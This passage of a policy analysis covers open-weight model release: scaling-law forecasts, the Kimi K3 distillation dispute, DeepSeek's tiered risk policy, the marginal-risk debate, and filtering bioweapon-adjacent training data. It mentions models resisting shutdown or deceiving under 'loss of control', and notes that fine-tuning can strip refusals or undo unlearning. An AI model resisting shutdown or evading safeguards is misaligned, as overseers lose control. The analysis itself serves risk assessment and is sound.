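| MMLU | 35.1 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 86% |
| Reading comprehension | 58.5 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 74% |
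| Commonsense reasoning | 60.8 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 58% |
| Code | 14.1 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 56% |
| AGI Eval (human exams) | 23.9 | 29.3 | 33.9 | 54% |
| World knowledge | 46.2 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 42% |
| Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 30.3 | 32.6 | 37.0 | 34% |

The average share is about 58%. The re-fit looks better than the 2022 constants because it predicts 54% for loss and they predict 91%, but benchmark scores do not rise in proportion to falling loss. Meta's changes to the data mix and cleaning may also account for part of the gain. The variation between rows matters more for safety, because the same doubling of data brought most of the benefit of a larger model on one test and a third of it on another.

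### How far to trust a forecast

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants fitted in 2022, which imply about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but they got about 20 with each of three ways of counting. Larger errors deliberately added to the counts could change the result, especially if they affected small and large models differently.

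Predicting the loss of a much larger model is harder. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used the usual software to fit the standard formula to four published sets of training runs, including one from Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The spread arose partly because the software had not found the best fit, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

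A different formula, from *Skaling* (2026), may help. It combines the exponents of the 2022 law with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked size and data, and its errors are mostly smaller when it predicts runs outside the fitted range. On one dataset, the error for the most distant runs fell from 9.82 to 1.57 when the fit used a limited selection of runs, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 when it used the full set.

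A developer should report a range of forecasts from several fits and check it with a training run of intermediate size. A forecast for twice the compute is much more reliable than one for 300 times the compute.

### Why small models get so much data

Chinchilla's balance leaves out the compute needed to run a model, which is why Meta trained its small Llama models for longer. A 13B model at 20 tokens per parameter trains on 260 billion tokens and takes about 2.0 × 10²² operations. Under the re-fit, a 7B model reaches the same predicted loss after about 576 billion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²² operations. The 7B model takes about 19% more training compute but has 46% fewer parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves 12 billion operations per token. These savings offset the extra training after roughly 330 billion tokens of use, which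 a popular model can reach quickly.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) builds this cost into the scaling law and reaches the same general conclusion. In its experiments, quality kept improving at ratios of up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it found that the standard fitting method overstates the benefit of extra data in data-heavy runs, so even the 0.019 in the worked example may be too high.

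For open-weight models, most of the saving goes to users, who run the model on their own machines, while the developer gains wider adoption. Developers have accordingly trained on more tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Alibaba doubled that to about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

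| Model | Parameters | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 2 | 29 |
| Llama 2 34B | 34B | 2 | 59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13B | 2 | 154 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 2 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 15.6 | About 1,900 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 36 | About 4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B active | Over 32 | At least 650 |
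| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B active | 32 | About 2,500 |

The last two rows are not quite comparable with the rest because they are for mixture-of-experts models, which have more capacity than their active size suggests. Dividing by all 284 billion of V4-Flash's parameters, rather than only the active ones, gives a ratio of about 113. Neither ratio has the same meaning as the 20 for a dense model.

Longer training also makes small models more capable, and more people have the hardware to run small models. A developer that trains its 8B model longer to please customers reduces the hardware needed for a given level of capability equally for customers and misusers.

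### What else changes between generations

Comparing the token counts of two model generations usually does not show how much of the improvement came from data, because developers rarely change one thing at a time. For Hy4 Preview, Tencent increased model size, context length and training data together, and ran a substantially larger post-training phase. Willison (2026) lists the change in size from Hy3, which Tencent had published only the month before: from 295 billion total and 21 billion active parameters to 770 billion and 49 billion. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* calls the result the largest gain between generations that the company has measured, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from each change.

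Data quality can matter as much as quantity. Bi et al., cited by Besiroglu et al., found that with better data, the best allocation shifts toward larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. The constants B and b are therefore specific to a dataset, and a developer that cleans its data has to fit them again.

Controlled experiments, or ablations, change one part of the recipe and keep the others fixed. They are the best evidence available, though usually from models much smaller than the final one. Some of Moonshot's results are useful here:

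- With compute held constant, increasing the total number of experts consistently lowered loss, according to jianyuh (2025), in *Read on Kimi-K2*, a technical blog post. Kimi K2 has 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and uses eight for each token. This gain needs no additional text.
- Attention Residuals, a K3 feature that lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, matched an ordinary design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.
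- For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot compared ten passes over the same encyclopedic text with one pass over ten rewritten versions of it. The rewritten versions raised accuracy on a test of short factual questions from about 24% to 29%.

The rewriting experiment uses synthetic data, which is text that a model produces for training. A rewritten paragraph adds as much to the token count as a new one of the same length, though it contains few new facts.

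Distillation causes a larger accounting problem, because a student model can gain abilities from a stronger teacher that would have taken much more compute to learn from ordinary text. The student's token count and training compute exclude the data and compute used to train the teacher. Sometimes the same developer trains both models. According to study notes on Hugging Face about K3's technical report, Moonshot trained nine expert models separately with reinforcement learning, then distilled them into the final model.

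Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, also adds capability without adding pretraining data. K3 practised agentic tasks in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The 2022 scaling law does not account for this kind of training.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers often measure all improvements in method together, by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate, published in 2024, that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year.

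*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a more direct method, looking for newer models that match an older one with less compute. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year. The paper has few such pairs and calls the method quite unreliable. Distillation could inflate these figures, because a student model may match an older model with little compute only after other compute has been used to train its teacher.

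*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) divides the gains of roughly a decade into parts:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers | 352 times |
| Balancing size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

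An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000 times, so a considerable part remains unexplained. The table is for a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations in 2023, and the benefit of transformers was smaller at lower budgets. A developer that measures an improvement on small models may therefore misjudge its value in a large run. Choosing the right amount of training data gave a gain of less than a factor of four, while one change of architecture gave a gain in the hundreds. Such changes are rare, however, and the table gives no reason to expect another in the next generation.

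A gain of about 3 times a year is a reasonable central assumption for planning, and a cautious developer would also consider what happens if the true gain is 10 times a year.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, K3 came close to the best closed models on general benchmarks, and people disagreed about why. In its launch post, Moonshot credited new methods, which gave an estimated 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. It did not say how many tokens K3 was trained on, so outsiders could not check how much additional data contributed.

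In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, gave more weight to model size. He thought K3's 2.8 trillion parameters explained many of its gains, and that it performed roughly as one would expect from a Kimi model that large. K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He also expected K3 to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

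A simple calculation supports him in part. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, K3's larger number of active parameters would have required about 3.3 times the compute. Combined with the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, that would be equivalent to eight times K2's compute, with size accounting for slightly more than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. But Moonshot probably changed the token count too, and the 2.5-fold figure is the company's own estimate.

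The most contentious explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's results in cyberattack tests fit the accusation. codepointer reports that K3 scored 57.1 on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, close to Fable 5's 59.9. But when the British and American government institutes tested models on developing exploits for Chrome, K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's public answers would have provided few examples of this skill to a model trained on them.

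That is suggestive but not strong evidence. The same gap would appear if Moonshot had done little training on exploits, and the other Chinese model in the test, GLM-5.2, scored even lower. Mowshowitz thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story", which seems the most sensible reading of the public evidence. Size and better methods are enough to explain a large gain, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much the other causes added.

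### When new text runs short

The largest disclosed datasets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 in 2023 to more than 30 trillion for the recent Qwen and DeepSeek models. The supply of public human writing cannot keep pace with that growth. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) projects that developers will be using roughly all public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train small models for unusually long. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much text is usable. Moonshot cited the limited supply of high-quality human data as a reason to learn more from each token when it trained K2.

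A developer can train on the same text more than once, but the 2022 law doesn't cover this. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed, and D in their formula counts only tokens the model has not seen before. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Meta's two and a half passes over Wikipedia for Llama 1 were well within the four-pass range. A developer reaches that limit much sooner with a small, valuable collection, such as papers in a narrow scientific field, than with the web.

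Under Chinchilla scaling, training with 100 times as much compute requires ten times as much data. A developer with 30 trillion tokens would need 300 trillion, but training on them four times would be equivalent to having at most 120 trillion. The developer can make up the difference with a larger model, synthetic text, images and video, or more reinforcement learning. As developers rely more on these, a curve fitted to ordinary text will account for a smaller share of each generation's improvement.

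### Why size and compute are poor measures of danger

General performance is fairly predictable from loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that one can predict a model's average error over a set of tasks, even when it has trained far beyond Chinchilla's ratio. But averages don't show the individual skills that matter for a release decision. Hacking and weapons-related text make up a tiny part of any general corpus, so a model could improve greatly on them with hardly any change in its loss. A specific skill can also lag behind general performance, as with K3, whose exploit results were much weaker than a forecaster would have expected from its general scores.

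Long tasks add another difficulty. The government institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If a model had to complete every step on the first try, with the same chance of success at each step, it would finish the attack in about 3% of attempts at 90% per step and about 38% at 97%. Real attackers can retry and steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a modest general improvement can make a rare success common.

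A parameter count is an even weaker guide, because each generation performs better at the same size. Touvron and colleagues report that Llama 2 34B scored 62.6 on MMLU and 44.1 on Big Bench Hard, while Llama 1 65B scored 63.4 and 43.5. The newer model had about half the parameters and used about a quarter less training compute, though it was 4 points behind on AGI Eval. Tencent claims a similar result for 2026. TechNode reports that in Tencent's internal blind test of 203 engineering tasks, the 770-billion-parameter Hy4 Preview averaged 2.99 out of 4 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 averaged 2.94. A difference of 0.05 in a company's own test cannot show that Hy4 is better, but it suggests that Hy4 is unlikely to be much worse on that kind of work.

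A rule that exempted models below 40 billion parameters from full safety tests would have missed the change at 34B. Until tests show otherwise, it is safer to assume that each new model in a family could match the next larger size of the previous generation.

Compute is a better measure than model size because it counts both parameters and data, and some laws use it to decide which developers have extra duties. But a fixed compute limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the same capability takes 10²³ operations after two years. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regulators must include ever smaller training runs, or start with a very low limit,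 to keep detecting models of a given capability.

Lowering the compute limit every year would account for average progress, but distillation would still be a way around it, because a small model distilled from a dangerous one might use very little compute of its own. Many compute figures also cover only pretraining, so they leave out a long period of reinforcement learning.

Developers know a model's size and compute before training starts, so they can still use them to forecast its general capability and plan when to book outside testers and how much time the testers will need. To clear the model for release, they need to measure its dangerous skills directly.

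## Setting the safety threshold a model must meet

Before testing a new model, a developer has to decide which results would stop it from publishing the weights. A behavioural threshold limits how often the model gives harmful answers, an absolute threshold limits how much the model could help with a particular harm, and a relative threshold limits how far the model may go beyond what people can already download. A developer can combine these thresholds.

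### Limits on harmful answers

A behavioural threshold sets a maximum rate of harmful answers. The developer sends the model a fixed set of dangerous requests, counts how often it complies, and releases it only if the rate is no higher than, say, 1%. The test is inexpensive and easy to repeat for every model size in a family.

A low rate of harmful answers is more reassuring for a hosted model, because the company can ban a customer who keeps trying. Someone with a private copy can ask as often as they like. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, and 300 attempts give 95%. Someone with a copy can also remove the model's refusals entirely.

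The rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A weak model that answers every question about nerve agents with nonsense would fail the test, while a strong model that refuses 99 requests and gives correct instructions for the hundredth would pass. Behavioural limits are worth having for the many people who use a chat model as published, including people in distress, but they cannot be the main condition for releasing weights.

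### Limits on dangerous capability

An absolute threshold limits how much a model may help with a specific harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, mainly uses thresholds of this kind. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

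The most direct measurement is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Such studies are slow, and nobody can safely ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or attacks on simulated networks. These can overstate or understate the risk. A model may answer written questions well but be little help to a novice who lacks practical skill, or it may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools.

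Open weights also need a larger margin for later improvement. A company can retest a hosted model later and restrict it, but published weights stay available while other people develop better agent software and training methods. The threshold therefore has to cover what the model could do with those additions.

An absolute threshold does not account for marginal risk, so it can stop a developer from releasing a model that is no more dangerous than those already public.

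### Limits relative to other models

A relative threshold compares the new model with existing ones. This is easier to measure because the developer can run the same tests on all of them without deciding what score amounts to serious help. Some developers use the same idea to decide which weights to guard. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a framework that requires strong protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. Thieves would gain little from stealing a weaker model.

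The result depends on how hard the testers work on each model. If a developer fine-tunes an older open model for hacking but tests its own new model unchanged, the new model will look too weak by comparison. Comparisons with closed models have the opposite bias. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so an outside tester would probably underestimate Claude. The new model would seem closer to the frontier than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution.

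Developers often can't find published safety results to compare their models against. SemiAnalysis found such results for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. A developer that wants a reliable reference will usually have to test the other models itself.

An overall ranking is a poor basis for the comparison because a model can lead the closed frontier in one skill and trail it in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (the visible part of websites and applications) within a day of its launch, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But on exploits for Chrome, K3 scored less than half the average of the leading American models.

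### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek had long released model weights by default, and in an earlier explanation of how its models work, it said that it released all of them under the permissive MIT License. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, it did not mention any pre-release safety tests, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer that skips such tests will not know when a later model is dangerous.

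On 3 December 2026 the company published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for its own models. It covers four areas:

- Cyberattacks, which AI can make easier for people with little skill.
- Chemical and biological risks, such as help with designing or developing a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.
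- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

The Chinese standards committee TC260 also raised the last of these in September 2026, when it warned for the first time in its safety framework that the most powerful models might bypass safeguards and resist being switched off.

In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier, usually the best closed model, and uses the comparison to place it at one of three levels. The conditions below combine the accounts of the Chinese technology site IT之家 and of 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

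| Level | Capability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; committee approval |

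A red line is the amount of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after the company's protective measures and compares it with that limit. The safety margin is the difference between the two.

DeepSeek runs three kinds of test, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Capability tests measure what a model can do, propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and a third group measures whether the protective measures work. The difference between capability and propensity is important for loss of control, because a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it shows no tendency to do so, and most users will leave its tendencies unchanged. Finding no harmful tendency is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can train the model to behave differently.

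DeepSeek also decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer it on the website or through the API, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains. A model could therefore remain available on DeepSeek's servers indefinitely without anyone being able to download it.

Models are tested for weight release without the filters that protect the hosted service. TechNode and 刘 report that this applies to every open-weight candidate, whereas IT之家 lists it among the conditions for L2. The broader version makes more sense, since DeepSeek needs unfiltered results to assign a model to a level. Without the filters, the model still has the refusals it learned in training. An attacker would remove those too, so this test alone will underestimate what a downloader could do.

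An ethics committee must approve any weight release at L2 or above. It has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, law, policy, products and operations, and can invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, and the company acknowledges that experts do not agree. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company adopted the rules as a precaution while regulation is unsettled and expects to revise them. Revising them is reasonable in a young field, but it also allows the company to move a red line when a valuable model reaches it, and the record that justifies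 an L3 release is internal. 刘 doubts for similar reasons whether AI companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek did not name any model that it was withholding, so there was no public sign yet that the policy had prevented a release.

### An invented model, area by area

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model called Heron and can summarise its dangerous capabilities in each area as a score from 0 to 100. Real tests are messier, but invented scores can show how the levels work.

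| Area | Heron | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 45 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 60 | 65 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 55 | L1 |

In chemistry and biology, Heron is weaker than a model that anyone can download, so the policy does not call for a red-line analysis, though Heron still needs to pass the ordinary safety evaluations. The same is true of loss of control, but DeepSeek should look closely at Heron's propensity tests for that risk, because a less capable model can have worse tendencies.

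Cyberattack risk takes more work to assess because Heron scores 13 points above the best open-weight model, so DeepSeek has to compare Heron's remaining risk with the red line. If the red line is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and Heron consistently gets stuck halfway through a simulated attack even with good tools, the committee could accept the remaining risk and release the weights in stages, giving defenders access first.

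The release fails on manipulation. Heron scores one point above the best closed model. That difference could easily be chance, but under the policy a model that only equals the frontier is also L3, so DeepSeek has to show a safety margin. Its evidence is an experiment in which a few hundred volunteers talked to Heron for ten minutes, which is weak evidence about the effects of millions of conversations over several months. DeepSeek cannot show that the risk is below the red line, so it cannot publish the weights, even though Heron had no serious problem in the other three areas.

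DeepSeek may still be able to offer Heron through the API. On its own servers, it can limit automated accounts, watch for political campaigns and change the model if people misuse it. It could also train a less persuasive version and test whether that version can be released for download.

Suppose six months later another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 68 on manipulation. Heron, at 66, drops from L3 to L1 in that area and no longer needs a red-line analysis there. Heron has not changed, and nobody has learned anything new about how it would affect millions of people. The drop makes sense if the only question is how much risk Heron would add beyond models already available, but much less sense if the other company was careless in releasing its model.

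### What other developers require

In 2025, OpenAI applied both an absolute and a relative test to its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The absolute test was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The relative test was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might and concluded that it stayed below High and might add slightly to open models' biological capabilities, without substantially advancing their frontier.

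OpenAI can offer, through its own service and with sufficient safeguards, a model that reaches the High level. A downloaded copy would lack most of those safeguards, so an open-weight model effectively has to stay below High.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the steps an attacker would need to take. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and has three risk levels:

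- At the critical level, the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the threat scenarios. Meta would stop development.
- A high-risk model would provide significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it completely. Meta would keep it internal and try to reduce the risk.
- At the moderate level, the model would not provide significant uplift, and Meta could release it.

The word "uniquely" makes this threshold relative rather than absolute, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out with other tools. As those tools improve, fewer models will meet the definition of critical.

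Moonshot said its recent work had the narrower aim of not extending the cyber frontier, and it removed cyber-related training data. Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Whether Moonshot met its aim depends on which frontier it means. A model that stays below the best closed model could still be much more capable than anything people can already download, whereas a limit set by the best open-weight model would rule out any such advance. Moonshot's own hacking test shows that K3.1 Pro's safety measures had an effect, but not how the model compares with other companies' models.

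Thinking Machines asks about both the model and the ecosystem that would receive it. A capability score doesn't measure how well prepared that ecosystem is. A model that can find flaws in hospital software does less damage after hospitals have fixed those flaws, so a developer that was right to withhold the weights could be right to release them within a year. Preparedness is harder to assess than capability, because a developer can test its own model but has to rely on others to learn how well prepared the world's hospitals are.

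*Beyond the Binary*, the policy report by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that a model's degree of openness depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, with several options between full release and none. DeepSeek's levels are similar in that they determine how much evidence the company needs, but DeepSeek chooses the level by looking at other models. Under the report's proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate safety even when its competitors had not.

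### The marginal-risk argument

The case for relative thresholds comes largely from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. They argued that much of the research on misuse had shown that open models could do something harmful without asking what people could already do without them. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
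2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the additional risk from open models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write a convincing phishing email, for example, but so can a criminal without one. Spam filters and browser warnings rely partly on the sender and the link, and those checks work the same way whoever wrote the text. The model may therefore add much less risk than a demonstration of the email suggests. Kapoor and colleagues found stronger evidence that open models had worsened the problem of sexual images of real people.

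The argument is sound but limited. Withholding a model disadvantages researchers and small companies, so a developer should know what protection this provides. A test finding that a model "can explain how to culture a bacterium" does not justify withholding it if a textbook explains the same thing.

Kapoor and colleagues also use a broader comparison in their framework than many developers do. They include web search, closed models and existing defences, while a developer in a hurry may check only whether a rival has released a similar model.

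### How small steps add up

Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in risk add up. Suppose, for example, that every developer may publish a model up to 10% more capable than the best open one, on some measure of dangerous capability. If developers released one model a month, each at that limit, the best open model after a year would be about 3.1 times as capable on that measure as at the start.

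A strict rule against publishing any model that exceeded the best open one would keep the open frontier where it was. The frontier rises because real rules contain words like "significantly" and tests are too imprecise to detect a small advance. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' biological capability was a reasonable basis for one release, but the next developer to use the same rule would compare its model against the higher level.

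Developers who follow no rule also move the reference. If the reference is the most reckless release so far, one careless company can lower the standard for everyone. Transformer described the reasoning as "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" and expressed concern that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners.

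The objection is weaker for a model that is truly no more capable than existing ones. Ten equally capable models are more convenient for attackers than one and harder to take down, but they do not pose ten times the risk.

### How fast the reference moves

How far open models lag behind closed ones determines how soon a new ability becomes part of the baseline. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at roughly four to eight months. Both estimates overlap with or lie close to Hugging Face's more recent range, though the methods differ.

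If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and the average lag of three to eight months holds for that ability, an open-weight model will have it between April and September. Under a relative threshold, the ability then counts as already available. The threshold rises to the level of January's best closed model within the year, even if nobody has found a defence.

DeepSeek's levels would move at the same speed. A model that equals the best closed model in January would be at L3, then fall to L2 when a better closed model appears and to L1 when somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. A developer could avoid the L3 conditions by waiting. The delay would have some value because it gives defenders time to prepare, but only if they know what they are preparing for.

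A short lag also makes L2 very narrow. If open models lag the frontier by three months, one that is three months ahead of the others has already reached it. A new generation can easily make a larger jump, so a developer should prepare the evidence for L3 before knowing whether it will be needed.

These are averages over general benchmarks, and the lag can differ for dangerous skills. K3's exploit results suggest it is longer in at least part of cybersecurity. A developer should estimate the lag in each area with its own tests and repeat them shortly before release, since the frontier may have moved even if the last comparison was only three months earlier.

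### Fixed ceilings and cumulative baselines

One reply to the objection is to set an absolute limit that stays in place whatever others publish. Small steps are acceptable only until their total reaches that limit. Red lines can serve as this limit in DeepSeek's policy if the company keeps them fixed and also applies them at L1.

Developers can also compare each new model with the models available on a fixed date. OpenAI does this when it defines High capability in biology relative to the tools of 2021. Suppose a developer gives the open models of January 2026 a score of 100 for dangerous capability and allows a total increase of 30%. If each release raises the score by 10%, the first reaches 110 and the second 121. The third would reach 133, so the developer could not release it, even though the increase is still 10%.

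Both bind only the developers who adopt them. If a rival has already published a model at 133, a company that holds back its own loses customers and provides little protection. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly what it is doing. This exception is sensible for a hosted model, which the company can restrict again later. It is more dangerous for open weights, because the company can't recall them if it misjudged the rival's model.

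A ceiling is most useful when it applies to the first developer to reach it, which can delay the arrival of a dangerous ability for everyone, perhaps by several months, by withholding its weights. The tenth developer to reach it can cause almost no delay. It would be reasonable to let a late follower publish above the ceiling if equally capable weights have been public for some time and its own model adds no new skill or convenience. The developer should have to prove this for the particular risk area by testing both models with the same tools and the same amount of fine-tuning.

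A ceiling can also turn out to be too low. A cybersecurity skill that was dangerous in 2026 may be harmless once people have updated their software, and that would be a good reason to raise the ceiling. A competitor's release would not justify raising it, because unpatched systems would still be as vulnerable as before.

Most developers would probably do best to set a fixed ceiling in each area and use comparisons with other models to decide how much testing a model needs and how slowly to widen access. They can then apply a behavioural limit to the chat version. Before testing begins, the developer should write down which models it will compare with, which version of each it will test, how much effort the testers may spend, and what it will do with a result too close to call. With open weights, a result that close should count as a failure, because the developer can run more tests and publish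 later.

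## Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can recover it with little effort. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to train the model on it, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

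Researchers have also tried to make a trained model forget hazardous material, which they call unlearning. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing methods with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where each step adjusts the weights once. The paper tests whether a model that has never read the material resists fine-tuning for longer.

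### Defining the hazard and building a filter

The developer first has to write down what the model should not know. Filtering out all of biology would remove most of medicine, while filtering out only instructions for making a weapon would miss much of the relevant knowledge, which is in virology papers that never mention weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected for WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions cover subjects close to biological weapons but are not dangerous themselves. They used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

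The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage. More than 90% of documents had fewer and needed no further check.

The second stage was a classifier, a small language model that scored how likely each document was to be hazardous. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the team also had a model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles. Otherwise the classifier might have missed the same information in a different form. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

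The word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of that test set was hazardous, a far higher share than on the web, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flagged documents in real training data.

### Choosing the cut-off

The developer has to choose the classifier score above which documents are removed. A lower cut-off catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 20,000 are hazardous, and each hazardous fact appears in ten of the hazardous documents.

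| Remove documents scoring above | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents lost | Chance that at least one copy of a fact remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,000 (40%) | 10,000 (0.1%) | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3,000 (15%) | 80,000 (0.8%) | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 (5%) | 400,000 (4%) | 40% |
| 0.01 | 200 (1%) | 1,200,000 (12%) | 10% |

Catching 85% of the hazardous documents may achieve little. With a cut-off of 0.5, most facts still have at least one copy in the training data, as the last column shows. A model may need to see a fact several times to learn it, so one remaining copy may not be enough. But the calculation assumes that the filter misses documents at random. A real filter tends to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, such as text in a language it handles badly, so all ten copies of a fact could get through.

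Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 removes 160 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 removes 1,000 for each.

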